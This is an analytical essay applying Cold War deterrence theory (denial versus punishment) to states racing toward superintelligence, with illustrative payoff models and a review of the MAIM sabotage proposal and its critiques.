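# Deterrence by Denial and Deterrence by Punishment for AI Projects

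## Where the distinction between denial and punishment comes from

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade another party not to start something by making it expect a worse result if it does. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail, or to make its success worth little. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, so that even success would leave the other side worse off. Strategists worked out the difference in the late 1950s, with Soviet armies and American bombers in mind. Since 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to a rival state that may be about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. They ask whether a government that fears such a project should threaten to stop it or to punish the rival for it.

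In this debate, a dash is a concentrated attempt by one state to reach superintelligence before its rivals. It needs a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It may also involve an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and build their successors at machine speed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Dan Hendrycks as calling this the most credible path to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote the 2025 proposal that states should deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. Rivals fear that a dash could end in a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states could no longer resist effectively. The usual example is the United States and China, with either as the state that dashes.

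### Snyder's distinction and the aggressor's calculation

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, drew the distinction in *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, a Princeton University monograph of January 1959. He was writing about NATO, whose ground forces in Europe were much weaker than the Soviet Union's. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities with nuclear weapons, Europeans began to doubt that the United States would use its own to defend them. To explain what purpose American soldiers in Europe served if they could not hold their ground against a full attack, Snyder began by separating two sources of deterrence: the capability to deny an enemy the territory it wanted, and the threat of nuclear punishment for trying to take it.

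In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) went on to build a theory that combined deterrence and defence. Defence physically reduces the damage an enemy can do. Deterrence works psychologically, on the enemy's intentions, so a defence the enemy doesn't know about can stop an attack but cannot discourage one.

Four quantities matter to a state that is thinking of attacking: how much it values the prize, how likely it is to win it, how much harm it expects to suffer, and how likely the defender is to inflict that harm. Denial works mainly on the chance of winning. Punishment works on the expected harm and may leave the chance of winning exactly where it was. The Japanese strategist Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives a compact version of the calculation, which the political scientist Alexander George worked out.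 Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the probability that the defender retaliates, *C* the cost to the aggressor, *R* the damage it expects from retaliation, and *B* the benefit of the attack.

The inequality counts the benefit only where no retaliation comes. That suits a successful defence, which cancels the gain. It suits punishment less well, because an aggressor can seize the prize, suffer for it, and still have it. A small change keeps the two apart. Let *s* be the chance that the act succeeds, let *C* be the cost of attempting it, and let *p* and *R* stand for the probability and size of punishment. For a leadership that is indifferent to risk, the act then looks worthwhile when

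*sB* > *C* + *pR*

Suppose an aggressor values a prize at 100, has a 90 percent chance of winning it, and would lose 10 in the attempt whether or not it succeeds. With no threat, the aggressor expects a net gain of 80. If the defender threatens a punishment that would inflict a loss of 200, it has to convince the aggressor that the punishment is more than 40 percent likely. Deterrence by denial requires the defender to push the chance of success below 10 percent, or below 40 percent if its resistance also raises the aggressor's loss from the attempt to 40.

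If the prize is instead worth 1,000, a certain punishment of 200 no longer deters, and a one-in-twenty chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile even against the costlier defence. As the prize grows, punishment has to grow with it, and denial has to come closer to certainty.

Yamashita also draws on Snyder's monograph to compare how aggressors assess the two threats. Aggressors will generally consider resistance likely and punishment unlikely, since a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites a nuclear strike in return. But they will expect punishment to do more damage than resistance. They can also estimate the damage from a conventional defence fairly easily, because official information about it is plentiful, while the damage from punishment is much harder to estimate.

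### How nuclear weapons separated hurting from defending

For most of military history the distinction would have made little practical difference. A fortress, for example, deterred attacks because it could defend against them. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of Snyder's 1961 book, the weapons that discouraged an attack served equally well to fight it off until long-range bombers, and then nuclear weapons, changed this.

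The economist Thomas Schelling gave the fullest account of what changed in "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his account, armies used to stand between an enemy and the people behind them. In the First World War, the Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on Germany until they had defeated the German army. Only winners could do as they pleased to the other side's population. In the Second World War, aircraft and rockets could reach past the front, but with conventional explosives they could not decide the war in Europe. Hitler's V-2 rocket was meant to intimidate Britain, but its payload was not terrible enough to do so.

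In Schelling's view, countries could already kill on a vast scale before nuclear weapons existed. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given time and persistence. Nuclear weapons made such destruction fast, and they let a country inflict it without winning first, even if it is losing on the ground.

A state may therefore have enormous power to hurt a rival but very little power to stop it from acting. Schelling observed that killing a hundred million people in retaliation does nothing to stop the attack that provoked it. This gap leads to what theorists call the stability-instability paradox. If two states can each destroy the other, neither has much reason to believe that its rival would start a nuclear war over something smaller, so each becomes freer to provoke the other at lower levels of violence.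 The United States and China could each devastate the other with missiles, but that is little evidence of whether either could keep a research project in the other's territory from finishing.

### Force, coercion and compellence

Schelling's own distinction is between brute force and coercion. A state uses brute force to take what it wants or hold what it has by overcoming the other side's strength. Coercion uses the prospect of pain to make the other side choose differently. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve. Schelling gives the example of a jail. If it is meant to keep criminals off the streets, its success is measured by how many it holds, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, its success is measured by how few have to go there.

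A government can use its ability to strike a rival's data centre for brute force or for deterrence by denial. If it destroys the building to end the project, that is brute force, and it works whatever the rival believes. The government practises deterrence by denial when it lets the rival know in advance that it would destroy the building, so that the rival never starts the project. This works only if the rival knows about the threat and believes it.

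Coercion, unlike force, also requires the target to know what behaviour will bring the pain and to believe that complying will spare it. Schelling treated this assurance as the other half of the threat, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. There must also be some outcome that both sides prefer to the threatened one, so their interests cannot be wholly opposed. If China believed that the United States meant to cripple its AI industry whatever China did, an American threat would give it no reason for restraint.

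Schelling distinguished two forms of coercion, deterrence and what he called compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent do something, including stop what it is already doing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the threatening state draws a line and then waits. A compellent threat requires that state to act first, for example by imposing a blockade or sanctions that it will lift only when the opponent complies. It also requires a deadline, since without one the opponent can keep putting off compliance. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in an introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, applies this distinction to China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. Sailing American warships past the islands could never make China stop building. A blockade might have done so, much as the American naval quarantine did in the Cuban missile crisis.

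Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws the same distinction in terms of the status quo, which deterrence tries to uphold and compellence tries to change. The two tasks call for different threats from the start. With an invasion, one can usually tell whether a threat is meant to deter or compel. This is much harder to tell with AI, because a dash may grow gradually out of ordinary commercial research. Beijing may read a warning that an American president intends as deterrence as an order to shut down laboratories that are already running, or the other way round.

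### When deterrence works, and why denial is usually more reliable

Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a 2018 RAND Corporation essay that also appears in Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021), summarizes several decades of research. Its central claim is that deterrence depends on what the would-be aggressor believes. The actual balance of forces matters only insofar as it shapes those beliefs, which wishful thinking can badly distort. Cultural differences can widen the gap between belief and reality. Osinga and Sweijs warn that Russian and Chinese ideas of deterrence appear to differ dramatically from Western ones, which could lead to serious misunderstandings.

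Mazarr finds three conditions that do most to decide whether deterrence succeeds:

- *The aggressor's motivation.* A state that sees little reason to attack is easy to deter. One that believes it faces ruin otherwise, as Japan did in 1941, may be nearly impossible to deter. Leaders compare attacking with their other options, so making those options more bearable can help as much as making the attack more costly.
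- *Clarity.* The defender should make plain what it is trying to prevent and what it will do in response. The United States did neither before North Korea's attack in 1950 or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and both aggressors persuaded themselves that they could present the world with an accomplished fact.
- *Belief in the defender's capability and will.* The aggressor has to think that the defender can carry out the threat and would. A general reputation for toughness turns out to matter less than Cold War governments assumed, because leaders mostly judge whether a defender would act in the particular case in front of them.

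These conditions come mostly from the study of armed attack, and some apply to AI projects better than others. An invasion is hard to miss, so Mazarr says little about detecting the forbidden act. MIRI bases its own checklist partly on Mazarr's essay and adds that the defender must be able to monitor the red line. Lonergan doubts that a state could clearly define that line for a future superintelligence whose characteristics it cannot yet picture. She thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more feasible than deterring its development.

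According to Mazarr, most classic studies hold that denial is inherently more reliable than punishment. One reason is that an invader can see the forces in its path and has to plan around them. Snyder thought such forces were the surest sign that a defender values the place. The other reason is that punishment requires the defender to choose, after the damage is done, to do something harmful to itself and perhaps suicidal, and an aggressor may well bet that it won't.

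Schelling's remedy for this weakness was to remove the option of backing down. In the *Arms and Influence* chapter *The Art of Commitment*, he compares the problem to a soldier with a bridge behind him. An enemy who expects the soldier to retreat may keep advancing, but if the soldier burns the bridge, the enemy knows the soldier has to fight. States commit themselves in a similar way by signing treaties, staking their prestige in public, or stationing troops where an attack would have to kill them. Mazarr notes that such commitments are expensive and that governments seldom make them binding unless their vital interests are at stake.

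Snyder also gives an argument against preferring denial. An aggressor can see when a defending force is too weak to hold, just as it can see when one is strong. The prospect of punishment is uncertain, but it remains even when the local defence is poor. The preference for denial therefore assumes that the defender has a good chance of making the act fail. MIRI's essay questions this assumption for AI. MIRI argues that denial may be too weak a threat unless it almost guarantees that the rival's project fails, and doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down.

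### The defence of Taiwan in both modes

American policy towards Taiwan contains both kinds of threat. As MIRI describes it, the United States seeks to deter a large-scale Chinese attack on the island with the threat of severe economic consequences and possible military intervention.

To deter an invasion by denial, Taiwan can buy anti-ship missiles and lay sea mines, and American submarines and aircraft could join the fight. These measures lower the odds that a Chinese fleet crosses the strait and that the troops it lands can stay. In the terms used above, *s* falls and *C* rises. Chinese planners can count much of the equipment in advance, and they can expect Taiwan's own forces to use it, because a threat to defend one's homeland is among the most believable threats. They may well doubt that American forces would join. Mazarr explains that deterring attacks on a third party is harder than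 deterring attacks on oneself, because the fighting is far from home and the aggressor can doubt that the distant protector will come.

Sanctions work differently, because a cut in trade with the United States and its allies would not physically stop an invasion of Taiwan or remove an army that had taken Taipei. The threat deters only if Beijing believes beforehand that the sanctions would be imposed, would last, and would hurt China more than taking Taiwan is worth. Beijing has some reason to doubt all of this, since sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

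The United States deliberately keeps its promise vague, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. This conflicts with the condition of clarity, but an explicit guarantee can raise tensions and commit a country to a war it would rather judge at the time. Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan in the 1950s, got around American hesitation by moving a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese coast. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight, and Schelling judged that the United States would then probably have had no choice but to help them.

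### Where the categories blur

Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment, and the standard definitions overlap. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture text on nuclear strategy, describes denial as convincing an adversary that an attack will not succeed at anything near an acceptable cost. By that definition, an invasion that succeeds but kills too many of the attacker's soldiers also counts as denied. Mazarr likewise argues that a defender need not be able to win. It may be enough to rule out a quick, easy victory and leave the aggressor facing a long and painful war, which is a punishment in the ordinary sense of the word.

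One kind of threat can also strengthen the other. Snyder used this to explain why the United States kept soldiers in Europe who could not have stopped a full Soviet attack. To get past them, Moscow would have had to kill Americans and mount a larger, more conspicuous offensive. Both made it more believable that the United States would use its bombers, so even a weak means of denial raised the probability of punishment.

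The purpose of an action can also be unclear. Schelling pointed out that it was never quite clear whether the naval blockades of the two world wars were meant to make life unendurable for civilians or to deprive armies of supplies. Governments did not need to decide, since they welcomed either result. An attack can also look like punishment to one group and denial to another. The bombing of London in 1940 threatened ordinary Londoners with pain, while for Churchill's government it mainly meant lost working hours.

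Sabotage of an AI project can also combine denial and punishment. An intruder who quietly corrupts the training of a model wastes the rival's time and some electricity, which is close to pure denial. A missile that flattens the data centre also denies the rival the training run, but it destroys chips and power equipment that the rival could have used for other work, and it may kill the people inside. These additional harms count as punishment because they go beyond the project's failure.

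MIRI places the boundary at much the same point when it examines the sabotage proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. The proposal includes an escalation ladder that runs from covert interference up to attacks on assets unrelated to AI. The upper rungs are punishment, even if the purpose is still to stop a project. A state that turns to these because sabotage has only slowed its rival must now convince that rival that it would risk a wider war to inflict damage that may not stop the project either.

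## What a state weighs before a dash toward superintelligence

A government that doesn't attack its neighbour usually ends up about where it started, so the inequality for an armed attack could assign restraint a value of zero. Restraint in AI may leave a state worse off. If China held back while the United States carried on, China might later face an American superintelligence. A state in that position compares the dash with what it expects to happen if it abstains, so a rival's threat deters it only by making the dash look worse than abstaining.

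A slightly larger model can include this. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers that show how different threats interact.

### The terms of the choice

In this model, threats deter a dash when

*p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)*V* − *K* − *P* < *w*

The left side is what the state expects from dashing, and the right side is what it expects from abstaining. Here *p* is the chance of success, whereas in George's formula it was the chance of retaliation.

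- *p* is the chance that the dash succeeds if nobody interferes.
- *V* is what success would be worth to the dashing state.
- *K* is the cost of trying, which the state cannot recover.
- *d* is the share of the chance of success that rivals remove through sabotage or by withholding compute and other inputs.
- *r* is the share of the gain that other countries' defences remove.
- *P* is the punishment the state expects.
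- *w* is the value of abstaining.

Denial works through *d* and *r*, and punishment through *P*. MIRI's deterrence checklist includes much the same test, that the threat must outweigh the rival's potential net gains. It also requires that the rival respond to incentives, which is already assumed in the model.

*P* depends on what the threatening state punishes. If it punishes the attempt, *P* = *qS*, where *S* is the severity of the punishment and *q* is its credibility, meaning how likely the dashing state thinks the punishment is. If it punishes only success, *P* = *p*(1 − *d*)*q*(1 − *a*)*S*. This is smaller, because a failed dash goes unpunished and a winner might use its superintelligence to neutralise a share *a* of its rival's power to punish.

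### Working through an example

Suppose a dash has a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10. Abstaining is worth zero, and the state believes there is an even chance that its rival would carry out a punishment. Without interference, the state expects a net gain of 50, so it dashes.

To deter the state by sabotage alone, the rival has to cut the state's chance of success by more than 83 percent, to below 10 percent. Combining sabotage with defences requires less of each, because their effects multiply. If each cuts the expected gain by 60 percent, it falls to 9.6, just below the cost of trying.

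To deter a dash by punishing the attempt, the punishment's severity must exceed 100, the value of the prize. If only success is punished, the severity must exceed about 167, because four dashes in ten fail and go unpunished. That figure would rise to about 1,667 if a winner could neutralise nine-tenths of the punishing power. If the threat were less credible, and the dashing state put the chance of punishment at one in ten instead of one in two, each of these figures would be five times as high.

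Sabotage that is too weak to deter alone can still make deterrence by punishment much easier. If it halves the chance of success, the expected net gain falls to 20, and a punishment for the attempt only needs a severity above 40 to deter. Sabotage helps far less when the rival punishes after success. The required severity then falls only from 167 to 133, because the rival can punish only if the project succeeds, and sabotage makes that less likely. A state that wants to combine the two threats would therefore do better to punish the attempt, provided it can detect one.

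### Whether sabotage costs more than giving up

If sabotage is certain to work, *d* is 1 and the dashing state loses only *K*, here 10. It would still rather abstain, but not by much. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), identifies this weakness in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. A state that halts its AI development to avoid sabotage loses its programme, which is essentially what it would have lost to the sabotage.

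The objection grows stronger as *K* shrinks. A country that already has large data centres for commercial AI may need to spend little extra on a dash. If *K* is 1 instead of 10, sabotage has to remove more than 98 percent of the chance of success. Once the state has spent the money, it can't recover it by stopping, so *K* no longer affects the comparison. Any remaining chance of success then favours carrying on, unless the rival adds some punishment.

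Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. They make three points:

- A rival can tie its threats to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so push the dashing state toward safer ones.
- The dashing state has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research.
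- If it ignores demands for talks and transparency while the sabotage escalates, other states learn what it intends and can justify stronger measures.

The model supports the first point. Suppose the state could also pursue superintelligence by a slower method, with the same cost and a 30 percent chance of success. That method is worth 20 to the state, while the recursion is worth 50. Sabotage aimed only at the recursion then has to remove just over half of its chance of success to make the slower method more attractive, compared with the 83 percent needed to stop the state from trying at all.

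The second point is less certain, because protection can be a good investment. If sabotage would halve the chance of success, the dash is worth 20. If spending another 10 on security cuts that loss from 50 percent to 20 percent, the dash is worth 28. The state then has fewer resources left for research but is more willing to dash.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also change what counts as success. They say MAIM is meant to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Delay is worth a lot to a government that fears a careless accident or needs time to build defences, but less to one that fears its rival's victory whenever it comes. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't believe that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the full response they describe.

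### When abstaining looks worse than failing

The case for sabotage starts from the fear of domination. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises the argument that the first country to build superintelligence could use its early advantage to develop still stronger AI and better cyber weapons and defences, and so dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

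The same fear can make a state harder to deter. If it expects to be dominated, abstaining might be worth −30 to it instead of zero. A dash that is certain to be sabotaged is worth −10, so the state dashes anyway. In the model, denial alone cannot deter a state when *w* is below −*K*, and punishment has to make up the difference. The table gives the severity of punishment needed in each case.

| Situation | Punish the attempt | Punish success (*a* = 0) | Punish success (*a* = 0.9) |
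|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0, no sabotage | 100 | 167 | 1,667 |
| *w* = 0, sabotage halves the chance of success | 40 | 133 | 1,333 |
| *w* = −30, no sabotage | 160 | 267 | 2,667 |
| *w* = −30, sabotage halves the chance of success | 100 | 333 | 3,333 |

In the last row, sabotage makes punishment after success a less effective deterrent. Sabotage lowers the chance of success and therefore of punishment, and the frightened state cares more about the lower risk of punishment than about the lost chance of winning.

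These results depend on what happens to a state that tries and fails. In the model, it loses only *K*, as if the attempt itself removed the danger of domination. That could be roughly right if even a sabotaged project left the state with much better AI than it would otherwise have had. But a failed dash may leave the state as exposed as abstaining would, so that it loses the 30 either way. In that case, sabotage that is certain to work deters the state again. To deter it without other threats, sabotage must remove about 87 percent of the project's chance of success, slightly more than before, because winning now also saves the state from domination.

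The threatening state can also try to make abstaining more attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the model, assurance raises *w* and resilience raises *r*.

The value of abstaining also depends on what the rival does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between normal development and faster, riskier development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates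 has a probability *x* of finishing first, where *x* is less than half.

If the rival develops normally, a country gains by accelerating when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one in four. Accelerating then raises a country's expected payoff by 20 before counting the shared danger, so it accelerates if the danger lowers its expected payoff by less than 20. Both countries end up worse off than if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers the payoff by more than 20, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it.

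Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases because once one country accelerates, both face the danger, and the other only lowers its own chance of winning by holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. In a version where the countries choose repeatedly, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and normal development brings large benefits in the meantime.

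### How much the prize is worth

As with an armed attack, a larger prize requires stronger threats, and the value of superintelligence is very uncertain. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, the punishment would need a severity above 1,180 to deter the attempt.

Some analysts see ways that leading in AI could bring a state very large gains. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One argument that it could is that growth after AGI might keep speeding up, so a country with a head start would keep widening its lead. The analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, but the sabotage proposal relies on the threat of such intervention.

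Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It describes how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. If Stokes is right, the same technology could benefit one country more than the other, and whoever builds it first would still have to put it to use.

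RAND built an economic model of when a temporary lead lastingly limits a rival's ability to compete. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology quality, intensity of deployment, and hardware. In the model, a lead lasts when progress in one area contributes to progress in the others. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could make even a short lead decisive.

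Leaders will act on what they believe the prize is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports some evidence of this from RAND exercises that asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. President Trump has publicly taken a similar view of the prize, declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

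### How the risk of losing control changes the choice

A state that builds superintelligence may fail to control it, which lowers the value of success from *V* to (1 − *l*)*V* − *lH*, where *l* is the chance of losing control and *H* is the resulting harm. If that chance is 15 percent and the harm is as large as *V*, the value of success falls from 100 to 70 and the value of the whole dash falls from 50 to 32. Sabotage then has to remove only 76 percent of the chance of success before the dash stops being worthwhile. At the same 15 percent chance, if the harm is more than about 4.6 times *V*, the dash is not worthwhile even without a threat.

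Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same 15 percent risk to ask when pausing would serve a country's own interests. They base the figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on that scale. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning after racing carries the 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone, while winning after pausing carries none. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

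For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three outcomes:

- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each pauses whatever the other does.

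Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that sprints is less sure of winning. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

The model may make pausing look easier than it is. At the lower level of uncertainty, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, so a pause in the model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and they acknowledge that different beliefs could change the result.

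Roussel and co-authors argue that governments increasingly see this cost as high, and point to the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and to the safety institutes that followed. But signing a declaration is easy, and is little evidence of whether a government would give up a lead. Two of the co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. The administration has also argued against regulation by citing the danger of falling behind competitors.

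Fear of losing control restrains a state less if it expects its rival to dash anyway. Loss of control would harm every country, so *w* falls along with *V*. A Chinese leader who thinks the United States will build superintelligence regardless may see little safety in staying out. Rendall and colleagues add that racing increases the danger because it takes time and resources from safety research and makes cooperation harder. If countries disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all.

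### Whether China is already racing

The evidence is mixed on whether China wants, or will soon want, to reach superintelligence first, although most of this debate assumes so. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with Chinese policy, which puts long-term development first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI, as Professor Gong Ke pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He took the omission to mean that the government puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy, not that it fails to understand AGI's importance. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), official priorities and limits on what the industry can do have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways, such as efficiency,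 adoption and building AI into physical machines.

Other evidence points toward greater ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that China's leadership now considers AGI attainable and necessary. It cites state investment in computing centres and research, and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion of AI investment. China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for the country to "explore pathways toward" AGI, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. After the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories had little interest in frontier AI.

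None of this amounts to a dash, because a company can aim for superintelligence without its government concentrating national resources on the project, and a plan to explore AGI sets no date for reaching it. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Xi Jinping again promoting open-source AI as a public good at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. But Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, and a turn toward secrecy would be one of the clearer signs of a change in policy.

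*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that Chinese leaders' awareness of superintelligence will grow greatly as AI becomes more capable, although the idea of a decisive advantage may remain too speculative for many officials. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing. An American threat could contribute to that belief. For example, if the threat raises the punishment China expects by 10 but lowers the value China places on abstaining by 20, it makes a Chinese dash more likely.

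## Threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds

The best-known plan for deterring a dash is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering ruin in return. Oscar Delaney notes in his assessment for IAPS that the proposal is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and they want governments to turn those threats into a stable standoff.

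### Who threatens whom, and over what

Any state that can reach a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage it. In the usual version, the United States and China each deter the other. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes an American threat of cyberattacks on Chinese AI data centres, and predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project. Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Delaney thinks this may give Russia more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since China can also try to compete.

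A bid for dominance triggers the response, whatever the bidder's intentions. If the bidder keeps control of a superintelligence, it could subjugate other states, and if it loses control, the AI could threaten their survival. The gap between countries' capabilities is what matters, according to a reply on the paper's behalf in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay. If two countries were certain to stay close in capability, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. An intelligence recursion is the main trigger because it could make even a short lead decisive. By the same logic, stealing a rival's model would count as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

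### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in a ladder. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can interfere. The higher rungs add punishment.

| Rung | What it does | Denial or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows how far the project has got | Neither by itself |
| Covert sabotage | Sets the project back while hiding who did it | Denial |
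| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project openly | Mostly denial, with punishment if the damage spreads |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or their power supply | Both |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten assets unrelated to AI | Punishment |

A state might escalate step by step because each step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the state is serious. It may also not know whether a mild attack will be enough until it tries one.

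Delaney's own list of possible Chinese actions goes further and includes assassinations of AI researchers, missile strikes and, at the top, nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country. He considers each step much less likely than the one before. The last would probably set American AI back by years, making it a far surer form of denial than a cyberattack, but it would also be one of the worst punishments any country has ever suffered. Threats to use the surest ways of stopping a project are therefore the hardest to make believable.

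### Steps meant to keep the standoff stable

States that fear a rival's superintelligence might attack too early or misread each other's attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to reduce this danger:

- Governments explain which acts of sabotage they would use in which circumstances, and tie them to concrete national security interests.
- They hold talks to clarify their red lines, and revise the lines as the technology changes.
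- They avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take the protection itself as a sign of a dash.
- They let each other verify what is going on, for example by checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

Simple forms of MAIM need no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push reluctant governments to negotiate, because inspections would be easier to accept than repeated attacks. Delaney adds that states which favour this arrangement should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

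### Seven conditions for deterrence

A month after the proposal appeared, David Abecassis tested it against seven conditions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and found that it fails or barely passes most of them.

1. *The rival can't get what it wants without crossing the red line.* Abecassis takes fully automated AI research as the line and finds it dangerously late. Very little separates AI that develops software by itself, which would be allowed, from AI that could produce a decisive weapon.
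2. *The threatening state can monitor the line.* This looks close to impossible. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after its main training. A foreign government has to make the same judgement through spies.
3. *It can communicate the line clearly.* The proposal doesn't define one precisely. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.
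4. *It is believably able to carry out the threat.* Abecassis doubts this, since he expects sabotage to slow a project and not to stop it.
5. *It is believably willing to do so.* Open attacks raise doubts because they could lead to a wider conflict. Moving up the ladder step by step might persuade the rival.
6. *The threatened cost is greater than the possible gain.* A delay is a small cost beside world dominance, so the threat would probably have to include punishment.
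7. *The rival responds to costs and benefits.* Abecassis leaves this one open. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a dash that is likely to fail, even if the expected gain favours it. But fear of a rival or pressure at home could push them to gamble. They might also let private companies carry on because they are afraid of spoiling their country's chances.

Abecassis considers the missing red line the biggest problem. He would rather states deterred much earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Those steps would be easier to monitor, but deterring them would hold back advanced AI in general and delay its benefits.

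### Why sabotage may only delay a project

The fourth condition matters most for denial. Abecassis expects developers to notice interference with a training run, since they track a model's performance closely. Even if they notice late, they can restore a version saved before the damage. An attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all the chips before someone responds, because the chips may be in several places, differ in design and belong to different companies.

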